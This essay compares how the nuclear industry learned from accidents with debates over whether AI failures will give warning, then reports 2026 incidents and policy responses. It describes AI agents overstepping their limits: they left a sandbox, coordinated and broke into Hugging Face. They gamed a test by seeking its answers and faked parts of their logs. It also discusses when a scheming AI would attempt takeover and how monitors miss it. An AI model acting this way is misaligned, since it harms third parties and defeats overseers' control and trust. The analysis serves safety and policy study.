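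*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) reached a similar conclusion by comparing a risk model with 99 real events. The model understated the frequency of accidents costing more than $1 billion by a factor of about 100. A risk estimate is a poor forecast if it leaves out the most likely causes of disaster. Defenders can reply that the models describe particular plants, and that nobody had calculated a one-in-a-million risk for an RBMK run by a crew that did not know how its control rods worked. But a forecast for a real plant has to account for its crew.

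### What the record cannot show

No reactor has had a disaster since 2011, but this is weak evidence that the reforms worked. Up to Fukushima, there were three accidents in 14,400 reactor-years. If nothing had improved, the 6,700 reactor-years since then would have been expected to bring about 1.4 accidents, with a 25 percent chance of none. That chance is too low, because a period that ends with an accident overstates the rate. Bennett and Snyder criticized studies that made a similar mistake by dividing the record after each failure. Leaving out the final accident raises the chance of no accidents to 39 percent.

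An accident-free run would have to last about 21,000 reactor-years, or almost 50 years, to rule out the old average at the usual 5 percent level. A reform that halved the risk would produce such a run only 22 percent of the time, so it would probably fail the test.

The timing of the accidents weakly suggests that the risk fell. Two of the three happened in roughly the first 4,000 reactor-years. If the risk had never changed, the chance of at least two happening that early would be about 10 percent. This evidence is weak because anyone who chooses that cutoff already knows when the accidents happened.

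One way researchers have tried to get more out of the data is to include smaller accidents. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette's *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) covers 174 events since 1946 and finds that the rate of accidents costing more than $20 million fell sharply after Chernobyl, to about three per 1,000 reactor-years, or a little over one a year worldwide. The typical accident became cheaper after Three Mile Island, but the most expensive ones became more extreme. Their costs follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of about 0.5, which means that an accident a hundred times as costly is only ten times as rare. Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as all the others combined.

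Some researchers call the very largest accidents "dragon kings" because they do not fit the pattern of the smaller ones, which suggests that something different might happen once an accident gets out of control. If so, the industry's extensive knowledge of ordinary accidents may not help much with the ones that matter most. But the evidence for a separate class rests on very few events, and the costs of both Chernobyl and Fukushima are rough estimates.

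The other way is to give recent years more weight. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, reject the simple Poisson model because accidents in different years are not independent. Their model gradually discounts old data, and it implies a tenfold increase after Fukushima in the risk of a meltdown somewhere in the following year. In the simple count, the third accident raised the estimated rate by only about half. Discounting old accidents makes sense if reactors have changed, but the estimated risk then falls during long periods without accidents and rises sharply after each one. Neither estimate shows whether the plants themselves became safer.

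### Better evidence that operators learned

Unplanned shutdowns are frequent enough to measure, unlike disasters. Around 1980 a typical American reactor had about seven per year of operation, and by the 2000s the typical reactor went a year without one. David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), in *Learning by Accident?*, found that the risk of an unplanned outage fell after Three Mile Island. They used a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how likely a running plant is to go down at each moment given its characteristics. Sudden shutdowns strain equipment, so reducing them removes one possible cause of accidents. The decline is hard to attribute to the reforms, however, because every American plant went through them at once and owners would have wanted fewer outages anyway, since an idle reactor earns nothing.

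In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explains how the reforms might have worked. The title refers to the industry's belief that another accident anywhere would ruin every company that owned a reactor. INPO used this fear by rating each plant and announcing the ratings at a private meeting of chief executives, where those with poorly rated plants had to sit among their peers. Good ratings also lowered insurance premiums.

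INPO criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but this peer pressure had little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote bluntly to the board, and the company's top executives left. Rees concluded that INPO's influence depended on the backing of a regulator that could close a plant.

At Davis-Besse in 2002, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the reactor's lid. Only a steel liner less than a centimeter thick still held back the pressure. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught the damage, and the NRC had let the owner postpone an inspection. People did at least recognize it as a near miss, and the NRC ordered inspections of similar lids. Its precursor program recorded no event as serious in the next two decades.

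The best comparison between plants suggests that a change of ownership can also improve safety. When states opened their electricity markets to competition, regulated utilities sold about half of American reactors to independent companies, and critics feared that the new owners would skimp on safety. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes at these plants with changes at plants that were not sold. Safety improved at the plants that were sold, and they also produced more electricity. Her summary for an LSE (2014) blog lists fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and less radiation exposure among workers, although she calls the estimates noisy. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as errors in the data and method and found much smaller, less significant effects on unplanned shutdowns. Hausman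 published a reply.

Even the smaller effect is evidence against the critics' fear. It also means that some of the improvement since 1979 may have had nothing to do with accidents, because a company that loses money whenever its reactor stops has its own reason to run it carefully. But this incentive works best against frequent, costly faults, and it gave TEPCO no reason to build a higher seawall.

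### Loosening the rules

Isaiah Taylor, who founded a reactor company, told NPR that American safety regulations were "largely reactionary to Three Mile Island" (Michigan Public, 2025). He was welcoming President Trump's May 23, 2025, executive order to overhaul the NRC. The order set an 18-month limit for deciding on new reactors. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) describes the order's focus as "balancing safety concerns with the benefits of nuclear energy." The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* lists the resulting rules, which the agency had nine months to propose and until November 23, 2026, to finish.

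By May 2026, the NRC had completed five of 27 planned rules and proposed seven, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear EOs* (2026). It fell behind on the biggest, the main licensing rule. The 553-page proposal came out on July 1, and the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, hoped to finish it around the end of the year or early in 2027. Two smaller rules became final in October. One sets deadlines for public hearings on licenses, and the other lets companies support an application with data from government demonstration reactors.

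Several changes affect the means by which the NRC finds out about trouble:

- In March 2026 the commission approved changes that, with earlier ones and cuts planned for security, reduce its routine inspection hours by 38 percent, according to NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. Security inspections alone would fall from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170.
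- A proposal from September would cut routine reporting and change which nonemergency events plants must report, according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026).
- In November the NRC narrowed the work of its independent safety advisers to new and safety-significant issues. An investor newsletter, Gayed (2026), in *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*, welcomed the end of mandatory reviews for 85 license renewals. Comments are open until December 17.

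The NRC has also proposed dropping its 50-year-old principle that plants should keep radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable," though it would keep the legal dose limits. It refused Senator Patty Murray's request for more time to comment.

The NRC justifies the cut in inspections by pointing to the fleet's better performance since 2000. The argument is reasonable, since inspectors' time is limited and the plants have improved. But the inspections may have caused some of that improvement, and Rees's account suggests that INPO could not simply take over from a weaker regulator.

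The licensing proposal would also let owners make more changes without asking the NRC first, if a risk model shows no more than a minimal increase in risk. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the proposal would focus safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks." Risk models are better suited to this role than the accident record alone suggests. Norman Rasmussen's 1975 study ranked small leaks as more dangerous than the huge pipe breaks that regulators then worried about, and a small leak led to the core melting at Three Mile Island. The harder question is who decides which risks are credible. Soviet designers did not believe that a crew would raise nearly all the control rods, and TEPCO did not act as though a 15-meter wave was possible.

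Romano's idea of expiry dates is also being tried. American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO* reports that future NRC regulations will carry a conditional expiry date of no more than five years, and that a requirement to assess whether new reactors could withstand an aircraft impact has been selected to expire in January 2027. A reviewer could learn as little from five accident-free years here as Romano's panel could from six, because even at the world's average accident rate, the country's 95 or so reactors would have about a 93 percent chance of going five years without an accident.

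The commission told NRC staff to assess the combined effect of its changes by December 2028 and then to review the agency's agreement with INPO. Even if the changes tripled the risk of a disaster from the world's average rate, the chance of no disaster between the March 2026 vote and December 2028 would be about 89 percent. The assessment will therefore have to rely on shutdowns, precursors and inspection findings, and the NRC will by then be collecting fewer findings.

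## Whether AI failures will give warning: the two main views

Nuclear engineers had a milder warning before each of their three best-known disasters, and their industry survived all three. People who study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether they can count on getting a warning or on surviving the failure. One camp expects AI to fail as other technologies do, often and mostly on a small scale, so that companies and governments can correct it as they go. Another thinks the most important failure would come without a usable warning and leave nobody able to apply the lesson. Others in between expect warnings but doubt that anyone will act on them.

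### Failures that come early and small

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for the hopeful view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" in the same sense as electricity and the internet. It can be important, but it will change society only as fast as people can reorganize their work around it. Researchers may invent new methods quickly, but someone has to turn them into products, and organizations have to learn to use those products. Factories took nearly forty years to get much out of electricity.

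They argue that adoption is slowest where mistakes do the most harm. Driving produced data that developers used to improve self-driving cars, which could then drive more. But developers could expand the driving only a little each round without risking accidents, so the process took more than two decades, while a program that could safely learn chess by playing against itself needed a few hours.

Their examples of failure are mostly small and fixable. Epic, a hospital software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis. Researchers found the mistake and could explain it, as crash investigators do. But the tool was already running in hundreds of American hospitals when outsiders published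 the miss rate in 2021, so even this modest failure took a while to become public.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to the "paperclip maximizer," an imaginary AI that takes an order to make paperclips so literally that it seizes the world's resources. They say such a system would have failed at easier jobs long before anyone trusted it with real power. A robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible might steal them, and its owners would switch it off and redesign it. They treat deception by AI systems as an engineering problem, saying that developers can examine the trained program inside an AI system and that better AI also helps them catch deception.

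*AI as Normal Technology* calls catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system acts against its makers' intentions and causes a disaster, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could show whether it is. It compares this risk with an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before more measurements resolved the question. The comparison also supports continuing to study misalignment, because the astronomers kept watching the asteroid until they knew. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to putting a risk in this category and then giving it low priority. Another reply, *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, grants that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies.

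Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, much as Wildavsky did, and oppose most attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands. They defend this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. When computer worms first spread and teenagers could knock out major websites, governments did not restrict access to computers. Instead, companies paid people to report flaws and improved their browsers, operating systems and updates. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that this transition was painful and that governments have invested too little in resilience against AI.

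Kapoor and Narayanan also had to revise their view after July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they argue that the year's incidents support their "continuity hypothesis," because agents got out of control and the public heard about it while the agents were still far from doing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks. But they concede that they had paid too little attention to failures during development and testing and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

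Those concessions weaken the original argument more than they appear to. Slow adoption protects hospitals and factories from a product they have not bought yet, but not from a system that escapes while its makers are still testing it. And a system's failure on an easy test is a useful warning only if its makers stop. According to Ana Maria Constantin's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI saw models getting out of their restricted test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue.

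### Releasing stronger models step by step

AI developers have their own version of the hopeful view, which they call iterative deployment. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI says it used to imagine artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most work, as a single moment when toy systems became world-changing ones. If that were so, developers could only rehearse, and they should treat today's systems with more caution than those systems seem to need, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it at first held back its language model GPT-2. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, and concludes that the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. On this view, release helps safety because real users find problems that testers miss and society has time to adjust.

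Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, thinks the company has misdescribed its own past. According to Wccftech's *Former OpenAI Policy Lead Accuses The Company Of Altering Its AI Safety Narrative*, he points out that OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and shared what it learned at each one, so that release was iterative deployment too. In his view, gradual release and caution belong together, and the success of gradual release is no evidence that the caution was excessive.

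*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) gives a recent example. Limited use inside the company revealed failures that its tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, improved its monitoring and then restored access. The small scale fits Wildavsky's view, but unlike an airline, OpenAI was the judge of its own repair.

Gradual release works best against failures that happen at random. If a model does *n* tasks without a serious failure, the true failure rate is, with 95 percent confidence, below about 3/*n*. A trial of 100,000 clean tasks is therefore consistent with a rate of up to about 3 in 100,000. If the company then lets the model do 100 million tasks, there could be up to 3,000 serious failures, which would be alarming but should be easy to notice. The calculation does not apply if the failure depends on something that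 exists only in the wide release, such as access to more money or more computers. A clean trial gives no evidence about such a failure, just as de Havilland's strength test gave no evidence about fatigue. OpenAI accepts part of this, writing that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

People can expect AI failures to be frequent without expecting them to be mild. RAND (2026) warns that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of the environment, and weighs the harm from accidents and contagion against the technology's benefits. Such incidents would give institutions plenty to learn from, but they would also do harm.

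### A failure that leaves nobody to learn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the general argument against trial and error in *Existential Risks* (2002). People learned how to think about danger from wars, epidemics and earthquakes, which were terrible for the victims but from which humanity as a whole always recovered. Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. After such a failure nobody could investigate the cause and write a better rule, so a society that waits for the first error before acting will be too late. He added that institutions shaped by ordinary disasters may be badly suited to existential risks.

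He considered the 1945 atomic bomb test the first man-made example, because some physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They could not safely find out by experiment, so they relied on calculations, which correctly showed that it would not. Such calculations can be wrong. In 1954 American designers expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release about 6 megatons, but it released 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of the lithium fuel. That error was survivable, and later designers corrected for it, but an equally large error in the 1945 calculation might not have been survivable.

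Bostrom's argument covers how to treat an irreversible failure, but not whether AI could cause one or whether milder failures would come first. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley address both questions in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and in *Will there be warning shots?*, a companion essay on the book's website.

They expect that a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly every kind of thinking, would not make a clumsy attempt to take control that gave people time to shut it down. A disaster with survivors would therefore almost have to come from a weaker system. But they doubt that people will learn the right lessons from weaker systems, because the danger does not shrink in proportion to ability. As they put it, an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the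 planet. Engineers would have to develop their safety methods on systems too weak to take over, then rely on them for the first time with a system that could. Yudkowsky has called this the "first critical try." The problem resembles the lethal jump that Ashby's homeostat could not handle.

Yudkowsky and Soares also use spaceflight to illustrate a different problem, diagnosis. On January 27, 1967, a fire in the Apollo 1 capsule killed its three astronauts during a rehearsal. NASA's engineers understood every part of the spacecraft, so they could trace the fire to a probable cause, worn wiring near a leaky coolant line, and see how the cabin's pure oxygen and flammable materials had made it worse. Six of the seven later missions that NASA sent to land on the moon succeeded. When a chatbot misbehaves, by contrast, its developers mostly retrain it until the bad behavior becomes rare. Yudkowsky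 and Soares say that AIs are "grown and not crafted," meaning that training produces billions of numbers whose workings nobody designed. Their example is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with users, which persisted in August 2025 after months of publicity about users who had become delusional.

NASA understood the fire less completely than the comparison implies, though, because the review board never conclusively identified what started it. NASA succeeded by removing the conditions that had made any spark deadly, including the pure oxygen on the launch pad, much of the flammable material and a hatch that nobody could open quickly. De Havilland tried something similar with the Comet and failed, because its list of possible causes left out the real one. So engineers can fix a machine without a full diagnosis if they understand it well enough to list what might have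 gone wrong. Developers may be able to write such a list for a trained model even if they don't understand it as well as NASA understood a rocket.

Whether a dangerous system would fail clumsily first also depends on what it stands to lose by waiting. As an illustration, suppose an AI that plans ahead values taking control at 1, a failed attempt at 0, and continuing to behave well at *w*. It does best to try as soon as its chance of success exceeds *w*. If *w* is 0.9, it waits until success is 90 percent likely, and only one first attempt in ten fails and serves as a warning. If *w* is 0.1, it tries at a 10 percent chance, and nine in ten first attempts fail. Developers replace their models often, which should lower *w*, since a model that misses its chance may not get another.

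This gives some reason to expect early, unsuccessful attempts. It also assumes that people recognize them as such. If developers respond by retraining the model until they no longer see such attempts, the model may have stopped making them, or it may make only those the developers cannot see.

### Warnings that people waste

In February 2023 Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, known internally as Sydney, threatened some users and declared its love for others. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the episode as an obvious failure that testing missed, apparently because nobody expected such long conversations, and note that the stakes were low. The pseudonymous writer Gwern concluded from the same events that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation." Nothing very bad happens in a warning shot, or people would call it a disaster. Observers who already expect worse see a warning where others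 see a minor bug that the company has patched.

The Hugging Face break-in has divided people in the same way. Much of the AI safety community saw a failure of alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their makers intend. Security specialists mostly saw a company that had skipped basic precautions. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, blames poor restrictions on the agents and a press too willing to repeat the industry's claims about how powerful its products are.

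Two people can give such evidence the same weight and still disagree widely about the risk. In a 2024 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, skeptics of AI risk put the chance of an AI catastrophe that ends or cripples humanity at about 0.1 percent. They said that a series of escalating AI disasters, causing 100,000 deaths or more than $10 billion in damage, would raise their estimate only to about 0.25 percent, which multiplies the odds by about 2.5. Someone who started at 20 percent and raised the odds by the same factor would reach about 38 percent. That person might want to stop AI development altogether, while the skeptics would still see a one-in-400 risk. The skeptics would have moved further than they did for the disasters, to about 1 percent, if testers found that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown.

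For such reasons, some advocates of a pause in AI development call the hope for warning shots a fantasy. In one of their scenarios, an AI that runs the equipment in intensive care units kills thousands of patients. Hospitals would report the deaths one by one and blame separate causes, such as a power cut or a faulty update. By the time investigators established the real cause, many people would have settled on another explanation.

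Yudkowsky and Soares add that people may learn the wrong lesson even from a disaster that everyone attributes to AI. If a terrorist used a chatbot to make a biological weapon, AI companies might argue that they must now hurry to build a better defense. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the COVID-19 pandemic as a precedent. Scientists had long worried about research that makes viruses more dangerous, and whether the virus came from a laboratory is still in dispute, yet by August 2025 such research continued around the world with few limits. In their other example, a disaster did lead to drastic action, but the action was misdirected. Officials who already wanted to invade Iraq used the September 11 attacks to justify the invasion, much as Copeland's drug bill was already pending when the elixir killed its victims.

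The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and geopolitics, examined which past shocks led to international agreements. Three Mile Island led to none, because the harm stayed inside one country. Within five months of Chernobyl, governments adopted two binding treaties, on early notification of accidents and on assistance. Fallout had crossed borders, radiation detectors had clearly identified its source, and the IAEA already had the experts and lawyers to draft a text that both sides in the Cold War would trust. Fukushima had the same top severity rating but led only to a nonbinding plan. COVID-19 killed far more people than any reactor accident, but governments took more than three years to agree on a pandemic treaty, which has no means of enforcement and does not include the United States.

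The newsletter derives five conditions from these cases: an existing institution, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, aligned political interests, and a ready-made remedy. AI does poorly on most of them. It has no equivalent of the IAEA, and investigators may struggle to determine whether a model, its operator or an attacker caused a given harm.

The conditions come from the same handful of cases they are meant to explain, and at least one of them looks too strict. Diplomats signed the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer on September 16, 1987, while the research flights that firmly tied the Antarctic ozone hole to those chemicals were still under way. The treaty began with partial cuts and became a full phase-out in 1990, after the cause was clear. It helped that the chemical company DuPont had substitutes to sell. Governments can apparently act on a strong suspicion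 if the first step is modest and they can tighten it later.

### What would change people's minds

Both camps expect weak systems to fail visibly, so the small failures of the past few years do not settle the dispute. The camps disagree about what happens as systems improve, and later evidence on four points could favor one side.

The two camps disagree about whether danger grows smoothly with ability. It might not, because a modest improvement in ability can turn a remote danger into a likely one. Suppose that taking control of some important system requires 20 successive steps, and that an AI has the same chance of succeeding at each. At 80 percent per step, it completes all 20 about 1 percent of the time. At 95 percent it does so 36 percent of the time, and at 99 percent, 82 percent. But an AI that succeeds at 80 percent of steps would complete about four on average before failing, so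 people would have many partial attempts to study if they noticed them. A steady series of incidents, including some with losses between minor and disastrous, would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view, while abilities that are nearly absent in one model and reliable in the next would support Yudkowsky and Soares's. Kapoor and Narayanan now say that they underestimated how quickly abilities could improve in fields such as hacking, which is some evidence against smooth growth.

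Another disagreement is over whether failing systems will hide their failures. The agents of 2026 were bad at hiding, as Kapoor and Narayanan stress, but the known cases are only the ones people caught, and the intrusion statistics showed how misleading such a sample can be. A better test is to compare detection rates over time. Testers could plant known kinds of failures, count how many the ordinary monitors catch, and repeat the exercise with each new generation of models. A stable or rising rate would support the hopeful view. If the rate fell as models improved, or if later audits kept finding old failures that nobody had noticed, periods without reported failures would be weak evidence of safety. Control could also be lost too gradually for any single event to stand out as a warning. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* on loss of control, a member of the think tank says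 the most dangerous case is one in which people lose control so gradually that they notice too late.

How hard a failure is to diagnose depends largely on the kind of cause people are looking for. Investigators can find that someone left a connection open without understanding a model's inner workings, and Kapoor and Narayanan argue that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. But closing the connection does not explain why the agents used it. Yudkowsky and Soares would have to reconsider if researchers could look inside a model, predict how it would misbehave in an untried situation, and remove the cause so that the behavior did not return in another form. If retraining keeps suppressing one bad behavior only for a related one to appear, developers are closer to the engineers who put the Comet back into service before they knew why it had crashed than to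 those who rebuilt Apollo.

Even if failures give warning, institutions may not act before the harm becomes too great to correct. Social media, an example Narayanan and Kapoor raise themselves, is awkward for their view because researchers still argue over what harm recommendation systems cause and regulators have been slow to act. Institutions could respond faster if they decided beforehand what counts as a warning, which would also partly answer Gwern. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) defines five levels. At Level 0 there is no sign of trouble anywhere, and at Level 1 signs appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same problem. The institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* places recent incidents at Level 2.

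A scale like this helps only if each level requires someone to act. The hopeful view would gain support if companies changed their practices after incidents at other companies, even if they had suffered none themselves, as airlines must when the FAA issues a directive, and if the time from first sign to repair kept getting shorter. Repeated failures of the same kind at a company that had already publicly explained one would support the pessimistic view.

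## What followed the AI incidents of 2026

Both camps can now argue over a documented case, the break-in at Hugging Face. Enough is public to trace events from the first signs of the break-in to the bills in Congress.

In the spring and summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing research models as agents, and one test measured how well they could hack. For that test, the company deliberately switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out attacks, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents instead got online, exchanged messages and, from July 10, broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. Nobody had told them to. About 1,200 agents found the messages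 and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories.

None of this raised their scores. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. OpenAI concluded that its agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible, and that its training had sometimes rewarded them for getting results in unintended ways.

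### The signs inside OpenAI

In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent exchanging messages, and agents reaching the internet when they should have had no access. On June 27, a security tool flagged suspicious activity. On-call staff traced it to the agents but decided the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. On July 4, the agents' activity overloaded a shared internal service and took it down. Security staff rebuilt the service, which also erased the agents' messages, and testing resumed. On July 11, agents were running code inside Hugging Face.

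OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the messages or understand what they meant, so the warning was lost inside one company, much as the Davis-Besse warning was lost among several.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on July 16, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's own alarm came on July 19. That was 54 days after the first unauthorized internet connection, almost four times the median dwell time that Mandiant reported for 2025. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the login credentials its agents had used, and found that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI told the public on July 21, although no law required it to.

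Most of this account comes from OpenAI. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published technical reports on August 26. The outside groups studied how the agents behaved. According to Mission Local, they agreed at OpenAI's request not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and repaired the failure. They could look at only 18 days, from June 26 to July 13, which left out the signs in May. An airline cannot set such limits on an NTSB investigation. The public therefore has independent evidence about the agents, but must rely mostly on OpenAI to explain why people did not stop them sooner. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in its summary it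 wrote that they "should have."

Fifteen state attorneys general asked OpenAI for more details in August, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena two days before the reports came out, according to CyberScoop. California's attorney general also opened an investigation.

OpenAI also says it already had software that could have caught the agents. The software reads a model's written reasoning and flags misbehavior, but nobody had turned it on for these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because OpenAI had already improved the software using what it learned from the incident.

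### Disclosures from other companies

When KQED covered the break-in that July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had escaped from tests. KQED warned that Google, Meta and others might have had incidents they had not disclosed. Within two months, Google and Meta both confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

Anthropic disclosed four such cases between July 30 and September 9. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company said it had told its models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. It judged that the models had behaved badly by discounting evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

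The timing suggests that OpenAI's disclosure led its competitors to search their own records, or at least to publish what they already knew. Arthur Andersen's collapse similarly exposed hidden frauds. Companies did not volunteer everything, though. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to an undisclosed incident from May in which agents had hijacked a German website.

In October, Anthropic disclosed some stranger cases. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a visa application. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August, none of which the department processed. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police in July.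 Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October, and they criticized the delay. Neither case involved hacking, so security teams had no intrusion to detect.

### California's threshold

California already had a law on reporting such incidents. SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires the largest AI developers to tell the governor's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, an official from that office, said the hack "did not meet the threshold." The law's text, the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, recognizes four kinds of incident:

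- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without permission, or alters or steals them, and a death or injury results.
- Harm results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of destroying more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a death or injury results.
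- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to bring out that behavior.

Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the losses came nowhere near $1 billion, so only the last kind, deception of the developer, could apply. It arguably did, because METR found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local, and the test was designed to bring out hacking, not deception of OpenAI. But the state would still have had to show a materially greater catastrophic risk, and its officials did not read the law as covering the incident.

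It would have made little difference to the public if they had. OpenAI disclosed the break-in two days after its alarm, well within the 15-day limit, and SB 53 reports go to the state, not the public. A broader definition would have mattered more in May. If the law had covered agents that got online without permission during tests, a report to the state would have been due by about mid-June, roughly four weeks before the break-in. Officials might have done nothing with the report, but OpenAI would have had to decide what the signs meant.

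Legislators had earlier considered a stronger bill, SB 1047, by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. It would have required outside audits and the ability to shut models down. Eight members of Congress from California told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's concerns were "hypothetical," and he vetoed it in September 2024. He argued that it could give the public false security because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. Wiener, who was running for Congress at the time he commented, believes that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident. His broader complaint fits the record. Politicians rejected a preventive law because the failure had not happened yet, then passed a reporting law that mostly applies only after someone is hurt. According to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*,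 late amendments also limited whistleblower protection to the four kinds of incident. An employee who had told the state about the signs in May might therefore have had no protection.

Newsom's office replies that the state can update SB 53. An analysis by the California Legislature says that the technology department must review the law's definitions by January 1, 2027, and annually after that. The Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing annual summaries of reported incidents on the same date. If its reading of the law stands, the first summary will omit the most widely publicized AI failure of 2026, and readers could easily mistake a short list of incidents for evidence that the year was safe.

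### What governments and companies did

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| July 23 | Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran | Introduced the AI Kill Switch Act |
| August | OpenAI | Paused some training for two weeks and delayed its Astra model |
| August 21 | OpenAI | Asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation |
| September 21 | Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler | Announced the Stop Rogue AI Act |
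| Early October | White House Super Intelligence Force, a new task force | Said developers must disclose incidents immediately |
| October | Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy | Proposed a bill on AI liability |
| October 16 | NIST (the federal standards agency), NSA and CISA | Published voluntary practices for handling AI incidents |
| November 19 | Representative Lori Trahan | Outlined a revised FRONTIER Act, a broader bill on advanced AI |

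Some of this work was under way before the break-in, as the drug bill was before the elixir. In May, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) set out the problem for NIST. Moran's draft of the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is time-stamped June 23. The draft of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is time-stamped July 13, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in.

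The kill switch bill would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to shut down their systems and to report serious incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown, and a company that defied it could pay up to $20 million a day. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* notes that the bill might not cover the event that drew attention to it, because it excludes incidents that happen during "red-teaming or other structured testing." The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. A lawyer could argue that the agents had left that environment once they were inside Hugging Face, but the bill does not define "other structured testing."

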